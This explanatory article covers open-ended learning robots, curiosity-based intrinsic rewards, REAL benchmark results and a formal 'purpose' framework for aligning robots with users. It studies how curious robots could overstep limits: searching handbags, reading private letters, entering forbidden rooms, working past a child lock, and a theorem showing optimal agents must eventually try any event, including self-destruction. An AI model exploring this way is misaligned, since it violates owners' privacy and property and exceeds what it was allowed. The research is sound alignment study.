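# Can designers state a robot's purpose well enough to keep it from learning the wrong things?

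## Robots that choose what to learn, and what counts as unintended knowledge

An open-ended learning robot has no fixed task and keeps acquiring knowledge and skills by setting its own goals. With most industrial robots, an engineer picks the job, and the robot does it or learns to do it. Roboticists became interested in open-ended learning because homes, offices and workshops pose problems that nobody can list at design time. *REAL-X* (Cartoni, Montella and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an assistant that tidies kitchens. Every kitchen has its own layout and objects, so the skills fixed at the factory would soon be inadequate, and the robot would have to learn new ones in the kitchen where it works.

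Suppose a family switches on such a robot in the morning and leaves without giving it a task. The robot swings its arm, hits a tin of tomatoes, and records the tin rolling away with its camera. It tries again from another angle. By evening it can push a tin roughly where it aims, open one of the drawers, and has learned roughly what is on the counter. Its designers hope that when someone does give it a task, it will already have most of the skill it needs. But it could also have reached into a handbag that someone left on a chair that afternoon.

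Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, and a few of its terms describe what happened in that kitchen. The state is the situation at a given moment, including where the tin is and how the arm is bent. A policy is the rule the robot uses to pick its next action in a given state, and a skill is a policy that reliably produces some result. A reward is a numerical score for what has just happened, and the robot learns by adjusting its policy to increase its rewards. A world model is the robot's learned prediction of what its actions will cause. With a good one, the robot can try out a movement in simulation before it moves the arm.

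Baldassarre and Santucci (2016), in *Future robots will learn through curiosity and self-generated goals*, use "goal" more narrowly than in ordinary speech, to mean an internal representation of one or more states or events, with two properties. The robot can activate the representation when the state itself is absent (it can represent the tin on the shelf when the tin is on the floor), and the activation then steers its attention, behaviour and learning towards that state. A robot with no task set from outside needs another reason to prefer one goal to another, so designers give it intrinsic motivation, an internal signal such as novelty, surprise or growing competence that rewards learning itself.

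Open-ended learning differs from related methods such as curriculum learning, in which a designer usually lays out a sequence of increasingly difficult tasks and so decides in advance what the system will know at the end. An open-ended learner makes many of those decisions itself, so it can learn things nobody wanted it to learn.

### Learning first, tasks later

It is hard to tell whether a robot with no task has learned well, so researchers usually divide its life into two phases. In the "intrinsic phase", the robot explores alone, without tasks or rewards from people. In the "extrinsic phase", people give it tasks it did not know about while exploring, and score the results. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) compares the two phases to childhood and adulthood, and adds that they often overlap in practice, since a robot may learn how to handle an object while doing a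 job for its user.

Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, write the objective as a formula, which they take over from the earlier benchmark work. Split into two steps, it runs:

$$V_\theta(g) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[R(g)], \qquad J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim \tau(g)}[V_\theta(g)]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, and $R(g)$ is the total reward the robot earns when people ask it for goal $g$. The policy $\pi_\theta$ picks each action based on the current state and the goal, where $\theta$ is the set of adjustable parameters in the robot's controller. Averaging the reward over the ways the robot might act gives $V_\theta(g)$, its expected score on that goal. $J(\theta)$ then averages these scores over goals drawn from $\tau(g)$, the distribution of all possible goals in the environment. The best parameters maximize $J(\theta)$,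 but finding them is difficult because the robot has to do so during the intrinsic phase, before it knows which goals will come up.

The REAL (Robot open-Ended Autonomous Learning) competition turned this formula into a test. In the version that Cartoni and colleagues describe, a simulated arm with seven joints and a gripper stands at a table with a shelf and up to three objects (a cube, a tomato can and a mustard bottle). The intrinsic phase lasts 15 million steps of five milliseconds each, or about 20.8 hours of simulated time. The robot then faces 50 tasks. In each one, it sees a target arrangement, the simulator moves the objects elsewhere, and the robot has 50 seconds to restore the arrangement. An object earns 1 point if it ends up exactly on its target, and the score halves with every 5 centimetres of error. The final score is the sum of the objects' points, averaged over the 50 tasks.

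### Why the objective has no notion of unwanted knowledge

The formula measures only what happens in the extrinsic phase. It has no term for what the robot did while exploring or what it holds in memory afterwards. In REAL, two robots that place the objects equally well get the same score, even if one has also learned to sweep everything off the table.

The distribution of goals makes the problem worse. Baldassarre and colleagues describe the test tasks both as representative of everything a user might ask for and as drawn from all the goals possible in the environment. These descriptions are nearly equivalent for a table with three objects, but they differ greatly for a house. A handbag with its contents spread over the floor is a possible state of a hallway, and therefore a possible goal. Taken literally, the objective gives the robot credit for being able to empty the handbag onto the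 floor.

Restricting $\tau(g)$ to goals that somebody would want is only a partial fix. Useless skills would then earn no points, and learning them would take time away from better practice, but a robot with time to spare would lose nothing by learning them. The restriction also doesn't address knowledge that the robot picks up while pursuing a goal people do want. A robot that has looked into every bag in the house will probably be better at fetching the car keys, and so will score higher. To discourage such searches, designers would have to add a penalty or a constraint, and they would need a way to detect the knowledge they wanted to penalise.

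Cartoni and colleagues wanted to study open-ended learning "in the purest and hardest form", so they deliberately withheld every kind of guidance from the robot, including the imitation and teaching on which children rely. Learning about simulated objects, such as a mustard bottle, also doesn't invade anyone's privacy. The same objective becomes a problem when robots pursue it outside the laboratory. Baldassarre and colleagues point out that simple test environments offer so little to learn that the robot's skills will probably match later requests, whereas in real, unstructured places the amount it could learn is potentially unbounded.

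### Irrelevant, unwanted and private

Unintended knowledge is information, models or skills that the robot acquires but its designers or users did not want. The term covers at least three different problems.

Much unintended knowledge is merely irrelevant. Baldassarre and colleagues complain that open-ended learning robots "get hooked on any possible experience deemed interesting" and end up with shallow knowledge of many things. What counts as irrelevant depends on the user. *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre, 2025) describes one user who wants a robot to work with toys, such as by picking them off the floor and sorting them into containers, and another who wants one to pick and pack fruit. Hours of practice with fruit are wasted for the first user, and vice versa. The harm is lost time, which can still be serious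 because exploration time is limited and a robot that has practised too many things may fail at the one job its owner cares about.

Other knowledge is unwanted because of what the robot can now do, or because of what it did to learn it. Baldassarre and colleagues give the example of a robot that breaks fragile objects while manipulating them. The robot may do this damage while exploring, and it may also keep a habit of gripping glasses as if they were tins. Some common ways of generating goals make this more likely. GOAL-Robots, a European project on robots that set their own goals, used a rule described in its final report, CORDIS's *Goal-based Open-ended Autonomous Learning Robots*. Under this rule, the robot forms a goal from any state that follows one of its actions and involves a novel change in the environment. A cup placed on a shelf and a cup in pieces can both satisfy the rule, since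 both can be new results of the robot's actions.

Then there is information that people consider private. Baldassarre and colleagues mention a robot that searches inside a personal bag, and one that enters a forbidden room. Nothing need break in either case. The robot might put every item back where it found it and close the door behind it, and the owner of the bag would still object, because the robot now has a record of what was inside. (A room may of course be forbidden for other reasons, such as a staircase the robot could fall down. Then the trouble lies in the visit and hardly at all in what the robot remembers of it.)

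How a robot keeps such a record depends on its design. The robot that Cartoni and colleagues built in 2025 extends an earlier learning system called LEXA, which stores its experiences in a memory buffer, trains its world model on them, and uses images from the buffer as goals to practise. A household robot of that type would keep a picture of the inside of a bag as training material, and might later try to reproduce the scene.

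Baldassarre and colleagues group the bag, the fragile objects and the room together as locations, objects or actions that a user or designer may find undesirable or unacceptable. The three problems need different remedies, though the grouping is reasonable for motivating a general framework. Wasted time matters in proportion to its amount, and the robot can make up for it by practising the right thing later. But more practice with fruit will not repair a broken vase or remove the contents of a handbag from the robot's memory.

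### Two standards of success

It therefore matters what someone means by saying that a stated purpose keeps a robot's learning on track. They may mean that the purpose focuses learning, so the robot spends more time and effort on what people want and learns more of it. Or they may mean that the purpose excludes learning that people do not want. A method can do one of these well and the other badly.

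If a purpose kept a robot on the right objects for 95% of REAL's 20.8 hours of free exploration, that would be an excellent result for focusing. The robot would still have just over an hour for everything else in the room, which is ample time to look into a bag. Excluding is the harsher standard because a single lapse can be enough to fail it. A robot left in its box would also meet that standard, so exclusion only means something for a robot that is learning a good deal at the same time.

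The standards also need different evidence. To show focusing, an experimenter tests the robot on the tasks people want and compares it with a robot that explored without a purpose. Cartoni and colleagues did this in 2025 with a simulated arm surrounded by a red, a green and a blue cube. They told the arm to learn to manipulate blue objects or, in other runs, green ones. The arm became better than unfocused robots at tasks with the cube it had been told about, and it lost some performance on unrelated tasks. This is good evidence of focusing but no evidence of exclusion, which Cartoni and colleagues did not set out to show. An arm told to focus on blue objects may be somewhat worse with the green cube and still know quite a lot about it. The red cube, which was irrelevant in every run, appeared in none of the 24 test goals, so the experiment did not measure what the arms had learned about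 it.

It is harder to show that a robot has not learned something. A robot that fails a test may lack the skill, or may have it without showing it during that test. A robot may also hold private information that doesn't affect its performance on any task. An experimenter would have to examine where the robot went and what it recorded, as well as how well it performs.

Focusing is probably enough for irrelevant knowledge. The sensible standard for private information is exclusion, or something very close to it. Rough handling seems to fall in between, since most owners would forgive a scuffed plastic box but not a smashed heirloom.

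### From curiosity to purpose

The worry about unintended knowledge came out of European research that began with the worry that robots learned too little on their own. That research grew out of developmental robotics, which takes infant development as its model. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) traces the idea to a programme by Weng and colleagues for machines whose tasks are "unknown at programming time".

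The Institute of Cognitive Sciences and Technologies in Rome (ISTC-CNR) took part in three successive EU-funded projects. IM-CLeVeR ran from the start of 2009 to April 2013, according to ISTC-CNR's *intrinsic motivation* page. Its robots were meant to behave "like children at play", in the words of ISTC-CNR's *IM-CLeVeR* summary, and later to reuse their skills on tasks set by users. GOAL-Robots, which ran from November 2016 to April 2021, added self-generated goals and supported the work on the REAL benchmark. Both projects assumed that skills acquired in play would prove useful, which was fairly safe to assume for a table with a few objects.

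PILLAR-Robots, which ran from October 2022 to September 2026, studied the case where it is not safe. The University of A Coruña in Spain coordinated the project, with five partners in Spain, France, Italy and Greece. Its central concept, "purpose", was what a designer or user wants the robot to achieve, learn or avoid, stated independently of any particular place. The idea came from Richard Duro, the project's coordinator. According to the EU's project description, CORDIS's *Robots that can "think" autonomously in purposeful ways for real-life scenarios*, purpose was meant to make robots more autonomous and lead them to knowledge that is "actually relevant" to the applications people have in mind. That description is about focusing what robots learn, but Baldassarre and colleagues, writing within the project, also considered something closer to exclusion. Their examples of purposes include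 "do not break things" and "do not interrupt humans while they are talking together", although they put the wider problem of aligning AI with human values beyond the scope of their article.

The project presented its final results in the autumn of 2026. Universidade da Coruña's press release *O CITIC da UDC impulsa unha nova xeración de robots* (2026) reports an EU contribution of close to four million euros and describes demonstration systems in three fields: robots that sort fruit and vegetables by size and shape, an educational robot and a museum guide, and systems for industrial workplaces that are not yet automated. The project also published a policy brief, whose recommendations include stronger human supervision, protection of privacy, and attention to people who are affected by a robot but don't use it.

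## How curiosity picks what the robot learns

A robot alone in a kitchen can't practise everything at once, so it needs a way to choose between the tin, the drawer and the chair with the bag on it. Intrinsic motivation gives each option a number, and the robot mostly picks the highest. Researchers have proposed many methods for computing this number, and the methods misdirect the robot in different ways.

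### Novelty and prediction error

The simplest signal compares what the robot sees now with what it has in memory:

$$r_{\text{novelty}}(s) = \min_{m \in M} d(s, m)$$

$M$ is the set of states the robot has stored, and $d$ measures how different two states are. The reward is the distance between the current state $s$ and the most similar state in memory, so a robot that maximizes it keeps leaving familiar states for unfamiliar ones. Other systems count attempts instead of measuring distances. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that invent their own practice tasks. It scores each pairing of an object $o$ with a skill $k$ as $1/\sqrt{N(o,k)+1}$, where $N$ is the number of earlier attempts. A pairing's score falls from 1 before any attempts to 0.1 after 99.

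A novelty-seeking robot can get stuck watching anything that keeps changing its appearance. A television gives the camera a new image every moment, so it may never become familiar. Counting how often the robot has seen each thing avoids this if it counts the right things, such as one television rather than a million pictures. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reports that counting visits reliably kept agents away from such screens in small grid worlds, but that counting isn't feasible in many environments with a large number of distinct states.

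Prediction error uses the world model instead of a memory. The robot predicts the result of an action, acts, and receives a reward equal to the size of its mistake:

$$r_{\text{error}} = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the camera image, $a_t$ is the action, $\phi$ condenses the next image into a short list of features, and $f$ is the model's prediction of those features. The robot returns to whatever it predicts badly. In a predictable world, these visits improve the model until the reward falls to zero.

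Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used this signal alone to train agents in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents trained without the score, or even a signal that a game had ended. With one type of learned features, they collected more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games, though curious agents did worse than random play in some games. Burda and colleagues suggest that game design partly explains the successes. Designers arrange levels so that a player who does well keeps seeing new things, and losing a life sends the player back to the start, which the agent can already predict. Houses are not designed this way, and the inside of a handbag may be as hard for a robot to predict as anything else in the hallway.

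### The noisy TV

Burda and colleagues also tested a well-known thought experiment, using a maze of nine rooms with a single reward in the room furthest from the start. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it, but agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agents an action that switched it to a random channel. The curious agents learned far more slowly, although some did reach the goal consistently after long training. An agent beside the television could keep earning curiosity rewards by changing the channel, because it couldn't predict the next picture.

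Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, give an exact account of the problem. They use surprisal, $-\log p(s_t)$, which is high when the model thought the new state $s_t$ unlikely. (Squared error is a special case, up to constants.) Let $h_t$ be everything the robot has seen so far and $w$ the unknown rules of its environment. For an ideal predictor,

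$$\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{surprisal}} \mid h_t] = I(s_t; w \mid h_t) + H(s_t \mid h_t, w)$$

The first term is the information gain, or how much the robot expects to learn about the rules from the new state. The second is the randomness that would remain even if the robot knew the rules perfectly. Practice shrinks the first term towards zero but doesn't change the second, so a robot that maximizes the sum ends up wherever the randomness is greatest.

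Burda and colleagues note that the noisy-TV problem can arise without true randomness, when a robot's model is weak or the robot can see only part of the situation. In a home, the most likely source may be the family, because people are hard to predict from a camera image. Rewarding prediction error could therefore reward a robot for following them around and recording what they do.

Researchers first tried to choose features that exclude the noise. Some systems keep only the parts of an image that help the agent work out which action it just took, so they ignore a television the agent can't affect. This fails when the agent can change the channel, as in Burda and colleagues' maze. A later method, random network distillation, has the agent predict a fixed network's output for the current image. The network adds no randomness, but a stream of new images can still be hard to learn. In the 2021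 paper on avoiding noisy TVs, the model estimates how much noise to expect so that the agent can discount unavoidable errors.

### Disagreement and learning progress

Another remedy is to train several predictors and reward the robot where they disagree. Cartoni and colleagues describe systems of this kind in their review of exploration methods. A common formula is the variance of the predictions:

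$$r_{\text{disagreement}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert f_k(x,a) - \bar f(x,a) \rVert^2$$

The $K$ predictors $f_k$ start with different random parameters, and $\bar f$ is their average. Their predictions differ for a drawer they have had little data on. With enough data on a flickering screen, they should all settle on the same average grey picture, so their disagreement and the reward fade even though every prediction is still wrong. The robot may need to watch the screen for a long time before that happens. It can compute the disagreement before it moves, so it can plan a route towards things it hasn't yet learned about.

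Learning progress rewards improvement directly. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it in 1991, and Elmoznino and colleagues write it as

$$r_{\text{progress}} = \log p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \hat w_t) - \log p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \hat w_{t-1})$$

where $\hat w_{t-1}$ is the model before it learned from the latest event and $\hat w_t$ is the model afterwards. An event earns a reward if studying it made the model better at predicting it. Pure noise earns nothing, since there is nothing in it to learn.

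The drawback is the computation needed to update the model again and again to see whether it has improved. Elmoznino and colleagues asked whether a sequence model that adapts to new data in its input, without retraining, could supply the signal with less computation. They proved that no reward built from finitely many predictions by such a model matches the information gain in every environment where one state influences the next. Good approximations exist where the result of an action doesn't depend on the current state. A kitchen is harder because a drawer stays open after the robot opens it.

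### A crate, a screen and a drawer

Suppose a robot has spent two sessions with each of three things, a crate of fruit, a flickering screen and a drawer. The invented numbers below give its average prediction error in each session. The fall in error between sessions is a simple measure of learning progress.

| | Error, first session | Error, second session | Fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit crate | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
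| Flickering screen | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Drawer | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A robot that follows prediction error goes to the screen first (0.90), then the crate (0.50), then the drawer (0.20). If it follows learning progress instead, it reverses the order, starting with the drawer, where it is improving fastest, and ignoring the screen.

Suppose the owner wants help packing fruit and keeps private letters in the drawer. A robot rewarded for prediction error wastes its time on the screen, while one rewarded for learning progress goes through the letters. If the owner swapped the fruit and the letters, the robot should choose the drawer instead of the crate, but with the same prediction errors it would make the same choices as before. The table doesn't include what the owner wants, and the formulas don't either unless designers weight curiosity by a stated purpose.

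The robot will eventually get to the fruit. If another session with the drawer lowers its error only from 0.20 to 0.15, the latest fall is 0.05, and the crate then ranks first for learning progress. A robot that follows learning progress for long enough works through whatever it can learn, starting with what it learns fastest. This is a real improvement on staring at a screen, and designers who only want to avoid wasted time should prefer it. It may well be worse for private information, since the robot can learn more from letters than from static.

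### Choosing goals by growing competence

A robot can predict how a drawer slides without being able to open it. Many open-ended learning robots therefore measure skill instead of prediction. They set themselves goals and practise the ones at which they are improving. Romero, Baldassarre and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Open-Ended Learning of Tasks with Non-Stationary Interdependencies*, define the reward for practising goal $g$ as

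$$\Delta C^g = C^g(t+t') - C^g(t)$$

where $C^g$ is the robot's competence at the goal and $t'$ is the time it spent practising. If the robot opens the drawer in 30% of attempts before a session and 50% afterwards, the session earns 0.20. Goals that it has mastered earn nothing, and neither do goals at which it makes no headway.

GRAIL, an architecture for choosing and practising goals, turns these rewards into choices. Santucci, Baldassarre and Cartoni (2019), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning of Multiple Interrelated Tasks*, describe a predictor that estimates the robot's chance of achieving each goal, with improvements in that estimate serving as the reward. The goal selector keeps a moving average $v_g$ of the rewards for each goal and chooses with a softmax rule, which in its usual form gives

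$$v_g \leftarrow v_g + 0.01\,(\Delta C^g - v_g), \qquad P(g) = \frac{e^{v_g/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{v_j/T}}$$

Goals with a higher average are more likely to come up, and $T$ sets how strongly the robot favours them.

Santucci and colleagues tested GRAIL on a simulated iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, which had to learn to touch six floating spheres. It mastered all six in about 1,700 trials, moving on from each as its progress slowed. In a second experiment, three spheres could light up only when a certain condition was on, and the other three only when it was off. GRAIL couldn't take the condition into account, so it wasted trials on spheres that could not light up, and after 4,000 trials it had passed 80% competence on only two. C-GRAIL, a version that could take the condition into account, learned all six in about 2,000 trials.

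The third experiment linked the spheres into chains, so the robot had to light one before it could light the next. C-GRAIL learned four of the six spheres but had trouble with the last one in each chain. Mastered spheres earned no reward, so it had no incentive to light them again as a first step. M-GRAIL mostly solves this by crediting a goal for the future learning it makes possible. It fully learned five spheres and reached nearly 90% on the sixth. The same credit could also lead M-GRAIL to learn something unintended, such as opening a gate because of what it could practise on the other side.

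If every $v_g$ falls to zero when learning is complete, the softmax rule gives every goal the same probability, and Santucci and colleagues did observe nearly random choices at this stage. The simulated robot could only touch more spheres, but a home robot that had finished learning the useful jobs would practise whatever else was on its list of goals.

Romero and colleagues added a layer that remembers successful sequences, and called the result H-GRAIL. They tested it on a Baxter robot that pressed buttons, and changed the dependencies between the buttons after 1,000 of the 2,000 rounds. The robot's performance dropped, which left room for improvement, so it practised again until it found new sequences. A robot should do this when its workplace changes, but an owner who fits a child lock to a drawer also changes the workplace. If the robot makes any headway with the lock, competence improvement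 will reward it for continuing.

Zhang and colleagues use the success rate itself rather than how it changes. They multiply the novelty of a task by $4\bar r(1-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the robot's average success rate with the skills the task requires. The factor is 1 at 50% success, 0.36 at 90%, and zero if the robot always succeeds or always fails. This keeps the robot practicing at a suitable difficulty, regardless of the task's purpose.

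### How useful free exploration turns out to be

If curiosity picks what a robot learns without regard to what people want, its value to them depends on whether what the robot learns proves useful later. The REAL competition tested this by letting robots explore freely and then scoring them on tasks they had not seen.

The first edition of the competition had six finalists and proved very hard, according to *REAL-2019* (Cartoni, Mannella and colleagues, 2020). In the first round, the best score was 0.235, and it came from controllers that stood still, according to *Round 1 completed*, a post on AIcrowd, the competition's host platform. Random movement scored about 0.100. The scoring gives partial credit for objects near their targets, so leaving them alone was often better than pushing them around. One team reached 0.134 with a controller that moved, but only after the deadline. The evaluator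 skipped the free exploration phase in that round, as AIcrowd's *Robot open-Ended Autonomous Learning Starter Kit* explains, so these scores are better evidence of how hard the tasks were than of how well curiosity works.

The REAL-X robots that Cartoni and colleagues built afterwards give better evidence. With one object, camera images and a ready-made pushing movement, a robot that explored at random scored 0.222 out of 1 on the later tasks, while a controller that acted at random during the tasks scored 0.021. When the robot had to control its own joints, the scores were 0.139 and 0.038. Free exploration taught the robots something useful, but they were still far from being able to tidy a kitchen. With two objects, the score fell to 0.095, against 0.060 for random control.

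Cartoni and colleagues then added an intrinsic motivation. The robot considered up to 1,000 random movements and made the first one that a neural network predicted would change the scene. This raised the share of movements that displaced the object from one in six to about half. But the scores rose only from 0.222 to 0.234 with the pushing movement, and from 0.139 to 0.149 with joint control. The standard error of each difference is about 0.009, only slightly less than the gains, so both could be due to chance.

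Without the added motivation, the robot gained most of its performance from its first 2,000 movements, or roughly the first 2.8 of its 20.8 hours, so it evidently did not lack more experience of the same kind. Cartoni and colleagues conclude that the robot should explore by looking for the actions its planner most needs, such as lifting an object onto the shelf. In a home, the later hours would have another drawback, since the robot would go on touching and recording things while getting little better at its job.

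Recent studies report larger benefits from curiosity, but in settings where people supply more of the direction. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, trained a simulated robot with wheels and an arm to follow commands such as "push left" combined with a colour and a shape. The robot trained on 60 of the 180 possible commands and was tested on the other 120. With a curiosity reward based on information gain, it succeeded on 85.1% of the untrained commands after 60,000 rounds of training, against 41% without curiosity. The robot without curiosity reached 80.8% after 120,000 rounds, so the main benefit was speed. Both robots earned a reward for carrying out the command, so a person's goal guided the training throughout.

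Zhang and colleagues' robots had no such reward during play. A language model proposed tasks, other models wrote and checked the code to carry them out, and the system saved code that worked as reusable skills. On LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the system later succeeded 43.8% of the time, compared with 23.2% for CaP-Agent0, a simpler coding agent that had not played. On a second benchmark, MolmoSpaces, it succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 21% for CaP-Agent0. Some of the gain probably comes from the extra planning and checking at test time. The fairer measure of play is the 8.9-percentage-point gain in CaP-Agent0's own success when the researchers gave it the saved skills in a simulator where the robots had never played. The language model may also have helped by proposing the sort of thing people ask robots to do, since it learned from human writing, but the formula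 that chose among its proposals gave such tasks no priority.

### An agent that must try everything

All these robots explore for a limited time with no guarantee of finding the best behaviour. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied what would follow from such a guarantee. Write $V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$ for the future reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $\nu$ after the history $h_{<t}$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ for the best that any policy could expect from that point. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if

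$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \left[ V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \right] = 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The standard is lower than it looks, because it compares the agent with the best policy from its present position. An agent at the bottom of a pit meets it by making the best of the pit. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that such agents are possible in theory, at least if they look only a bounded distance ahead.

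The theorem states that for any event, the agent will with probability 1 either cause it or reach a point where it no longer has any recognisable, repeated chance of causing it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in Cohen and colleagues' term, "incapacitated".

Suppose a robot has driven off a low step ten times, gained nothing, and stopped doing it. Some computable environment matches everything the robot has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after the eleventh attempt. If the robot never tries again, it stays below the optimum in that environment forever, which breaks the guarantee. So it has to try again, and the same argument applies after every further failed attempt. If each attempt has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon$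 at 1%, that chance is below 1% after 500 attempts and keeps falling towards zero.

The proof assumes that the guarantee covers every computable environment, including ones where a mistake is permanent and nobody resets the robot. It also assumes that the true environment never offers rewards that approach the maximum forever, since an agent receiving such rewards could safely stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents that only have to become optimal on average.

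The theorem covers any event, including looking inside a handbag. An agent with this guarantee would eventually look, unless the bag were moved permanently out of its reach. A low reward for looking wouldn't prevent this, because the agent can never rule out that the next look will bring a higher reward.

The theorem does not show that curious robots destroy themselves, because no robot in this section has the guarantee, and their learning methods consider far fewer possibilities than every computable environment. The result also applies only in the limit of infinite time and doesn't estimate when the damage would come. An agent can avoid this result by giving up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues give the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs all computable environments by their prior probability and may stop exploring if it decides that the risk isn't worth it. For practical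 designers, the theorem is mainly a reason not to treat "explore until you are sure" as a safe instruction.

Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor, possibly a human, choose its actions. They prove that in the long run Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often. But it may never discover a better approach that neither it nor the mentor would have tried, and it is safe only if the mentor can be trusted not to cause the harm people are worried about.

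## The formal account of purposes, goals and priorities

None of the curiosity formulas has a term for whether the drawer holds fruit or private letters. The framework of Baldassarre and colleagues supplies one by expressing purposes mathematically. A researcher can then ask whether the robot and the person have the same purpose, what that purpose means in a particular kitchen, and what the robot will do when two purposes conflict. The formalism takes the viewpoint of an outside observer who can see the person's preferences, the robot's controller and the world at once. Nobody has that view of a real household, which limits what anyone can prove about a real robot.

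### From a purpose to a state of the world

Suppose someone wants some apples in a basket on the table. Baldassarre and colleagues represent this in a "purpose space". One axis here could count the apples in the basket, and the other could measure how far the basket is from the table. A utility function $u_h$ gives every point in the space a number, often between 0 and 1. It might rise with the number of apples and fall as the basket gets further from the table. The human purpose is the set of points whose utility is not zero:

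$$P^U = \{\,p \in P : u_h(p) \neq 0\,\}$$

This set doesn't mention any particular basket or table, so the same purpose can apply in many places. A domain is one particular environment together with the robot's body. Within a domain, the person recognises the purpose by sight, and the human goal is the set of observations that satisfy it, such as the sight of three apples in the wicker basket by the window. Behind those observations are physical states of the kitchen. Write $\psi_h(s)$ for the point in purpose space that the person would assign to state $s$ after looking at it. The states that satisfy the purpose in domain $d$ are then

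$$S_d^h = \{\,s \in S_d : u_h(\psi_h(s)) \neq 0\,\}$$

The robot has matching layers. The robot purpose (called a "desire" in the 2024 paper) is an internal representation that is also independent of any domain. The robot goal is a set of the robot's own observations, such as camera images, which also correspond to physical states, $S_d^r$. Grounding translates the abstract purpose into concrete goals in one domain.

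A robot purpose can come from two places. A need is one that the designer builds in before use, such as keeping the battery charged, and the designer sets its utilities directly. A mission is one that the robot acquires during use, usually from a person, and it takes its utilities from that person. If $f$ matches each point $m$ of the robot's mission space to a point of the person's purpose space, then

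$$u_r(m) = u_h(f(m))$$

Needs can also concern knowledge. Baldassarre and colleagues give two examples: a need for a set of fruit images to train a classifier, and a need whose dimensions are novelty and competence. Curiosity is therefore one more need in the framework, and it competes with the others for control of the robot.

Everything outside the purpose has a utility of zero, which amounts to recording the person as indifferent. An owner who asks for sorted fruit and doesn't mention the handbag has given an open bag and a closed bag the same utility. A negative utility would mark the open bag as something to avoid, but somebody has to think of it and state it. The formalism also ties utility to what the person observes. If a drawer looks the same before and after the robot reads the letters in it, both states lead to the same point in purpose space and so have the same utility. (Baldassarre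 and colleagues do allow observations more abstract than sight, so a person who knew about the reading could in principle object to it.)

### Triangular alignment

A person and a robot perceive the kitchen through different sensors, so comparing their observations directly makes little sense. The framework compares the underlying physical states instead. Triangular alignment means that the human's goal and the robot's goal correspond to the same states of the world, or $S_d^h = S_d^r$.

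One example of a purpose is "each kind of fruit in its own container". One domain has bananas, pineapples, a basket and a case. Another has green apples, green pears, a pot and a plate. For simplicity, we assume that all the fruit of one kind goes into the same container. Each domain then has four possible arrangements, and the person is happy with the two that keep the kinds apart. The table compares four missions that a robot might have acquired.

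| Robot's mission | Bananas and pineapples | Apples and pears |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind in its own container | The 2 states the person wants | The 2 states the person wants |
| All fruit in containers | All 4 states | All 4 states |
| Bananas in the basket, pineapples in the case | 1 of the 2 wanted states | None |
| Same colour together, different colours apart | The 2 states the person wants | The 2 states the person does not want |

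The last robot is the most worrying because tests on bananas and pineapples, which differ in colour, would show perfect alignment. Given green apples and green pears, however, it would put them all in the pot and register the task as complete. Triangular alignment therefore has to hold in each domain where the robot works, and success in one domain is weak evidence of success in another.

Of the second and third missions, one is too broad and the other too narrow, and the difference matters for unintended learning. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) define a stated goal as misaligned if some sequence of actions achieves it without achieving what the person meant. "All fruit in containers" is misaligned because the robot can achieve it with everything mixed together. "Bananas in the basket, pineapples in the case" is not misaligned, because the person would accept every state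 that satisfies it. Triangular alignment is stricter and rejects both missions. For somebody who mainly wants to exclude bad results, the one-sided test in *Goal Alignment* is more relevant, and a mission that is too narrow may be acceptable.

Matching sets are not quite enough for alignment either. A purpose includes every point whose utility is not zero, even if it is negative, so a robot that seeks out exactly the states a person wants to avoid would have the same set as the person. The rule that missions inherit their utilities prevents this reversal if the inheritance works, so a useful check of alignment should compare the utilities as well as the sets.

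Baldassarre and colleagues accept that a partial match may still serve the person well, and they suggest that measures of the overlap could be developed, perhaps weighted by utility.

### One good result, or all of them

*A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework* (2024, revised April 2025) uses the term "autonomy-alignment problem" for the wider difficulty of keeping a robot's learning relevant to people's practical purposes while its behaviour fits what they want more broadly. The framework splits this problem into four sub-problems. Alignment means giving the robot purposes that match the person's, and arbitration means deciding between several purposes. Grounding means finding the goals that satisfy a purpose in the domain at hand. Competence means the ability to achieve those goals reliably, which the robot has to acquire through practice.

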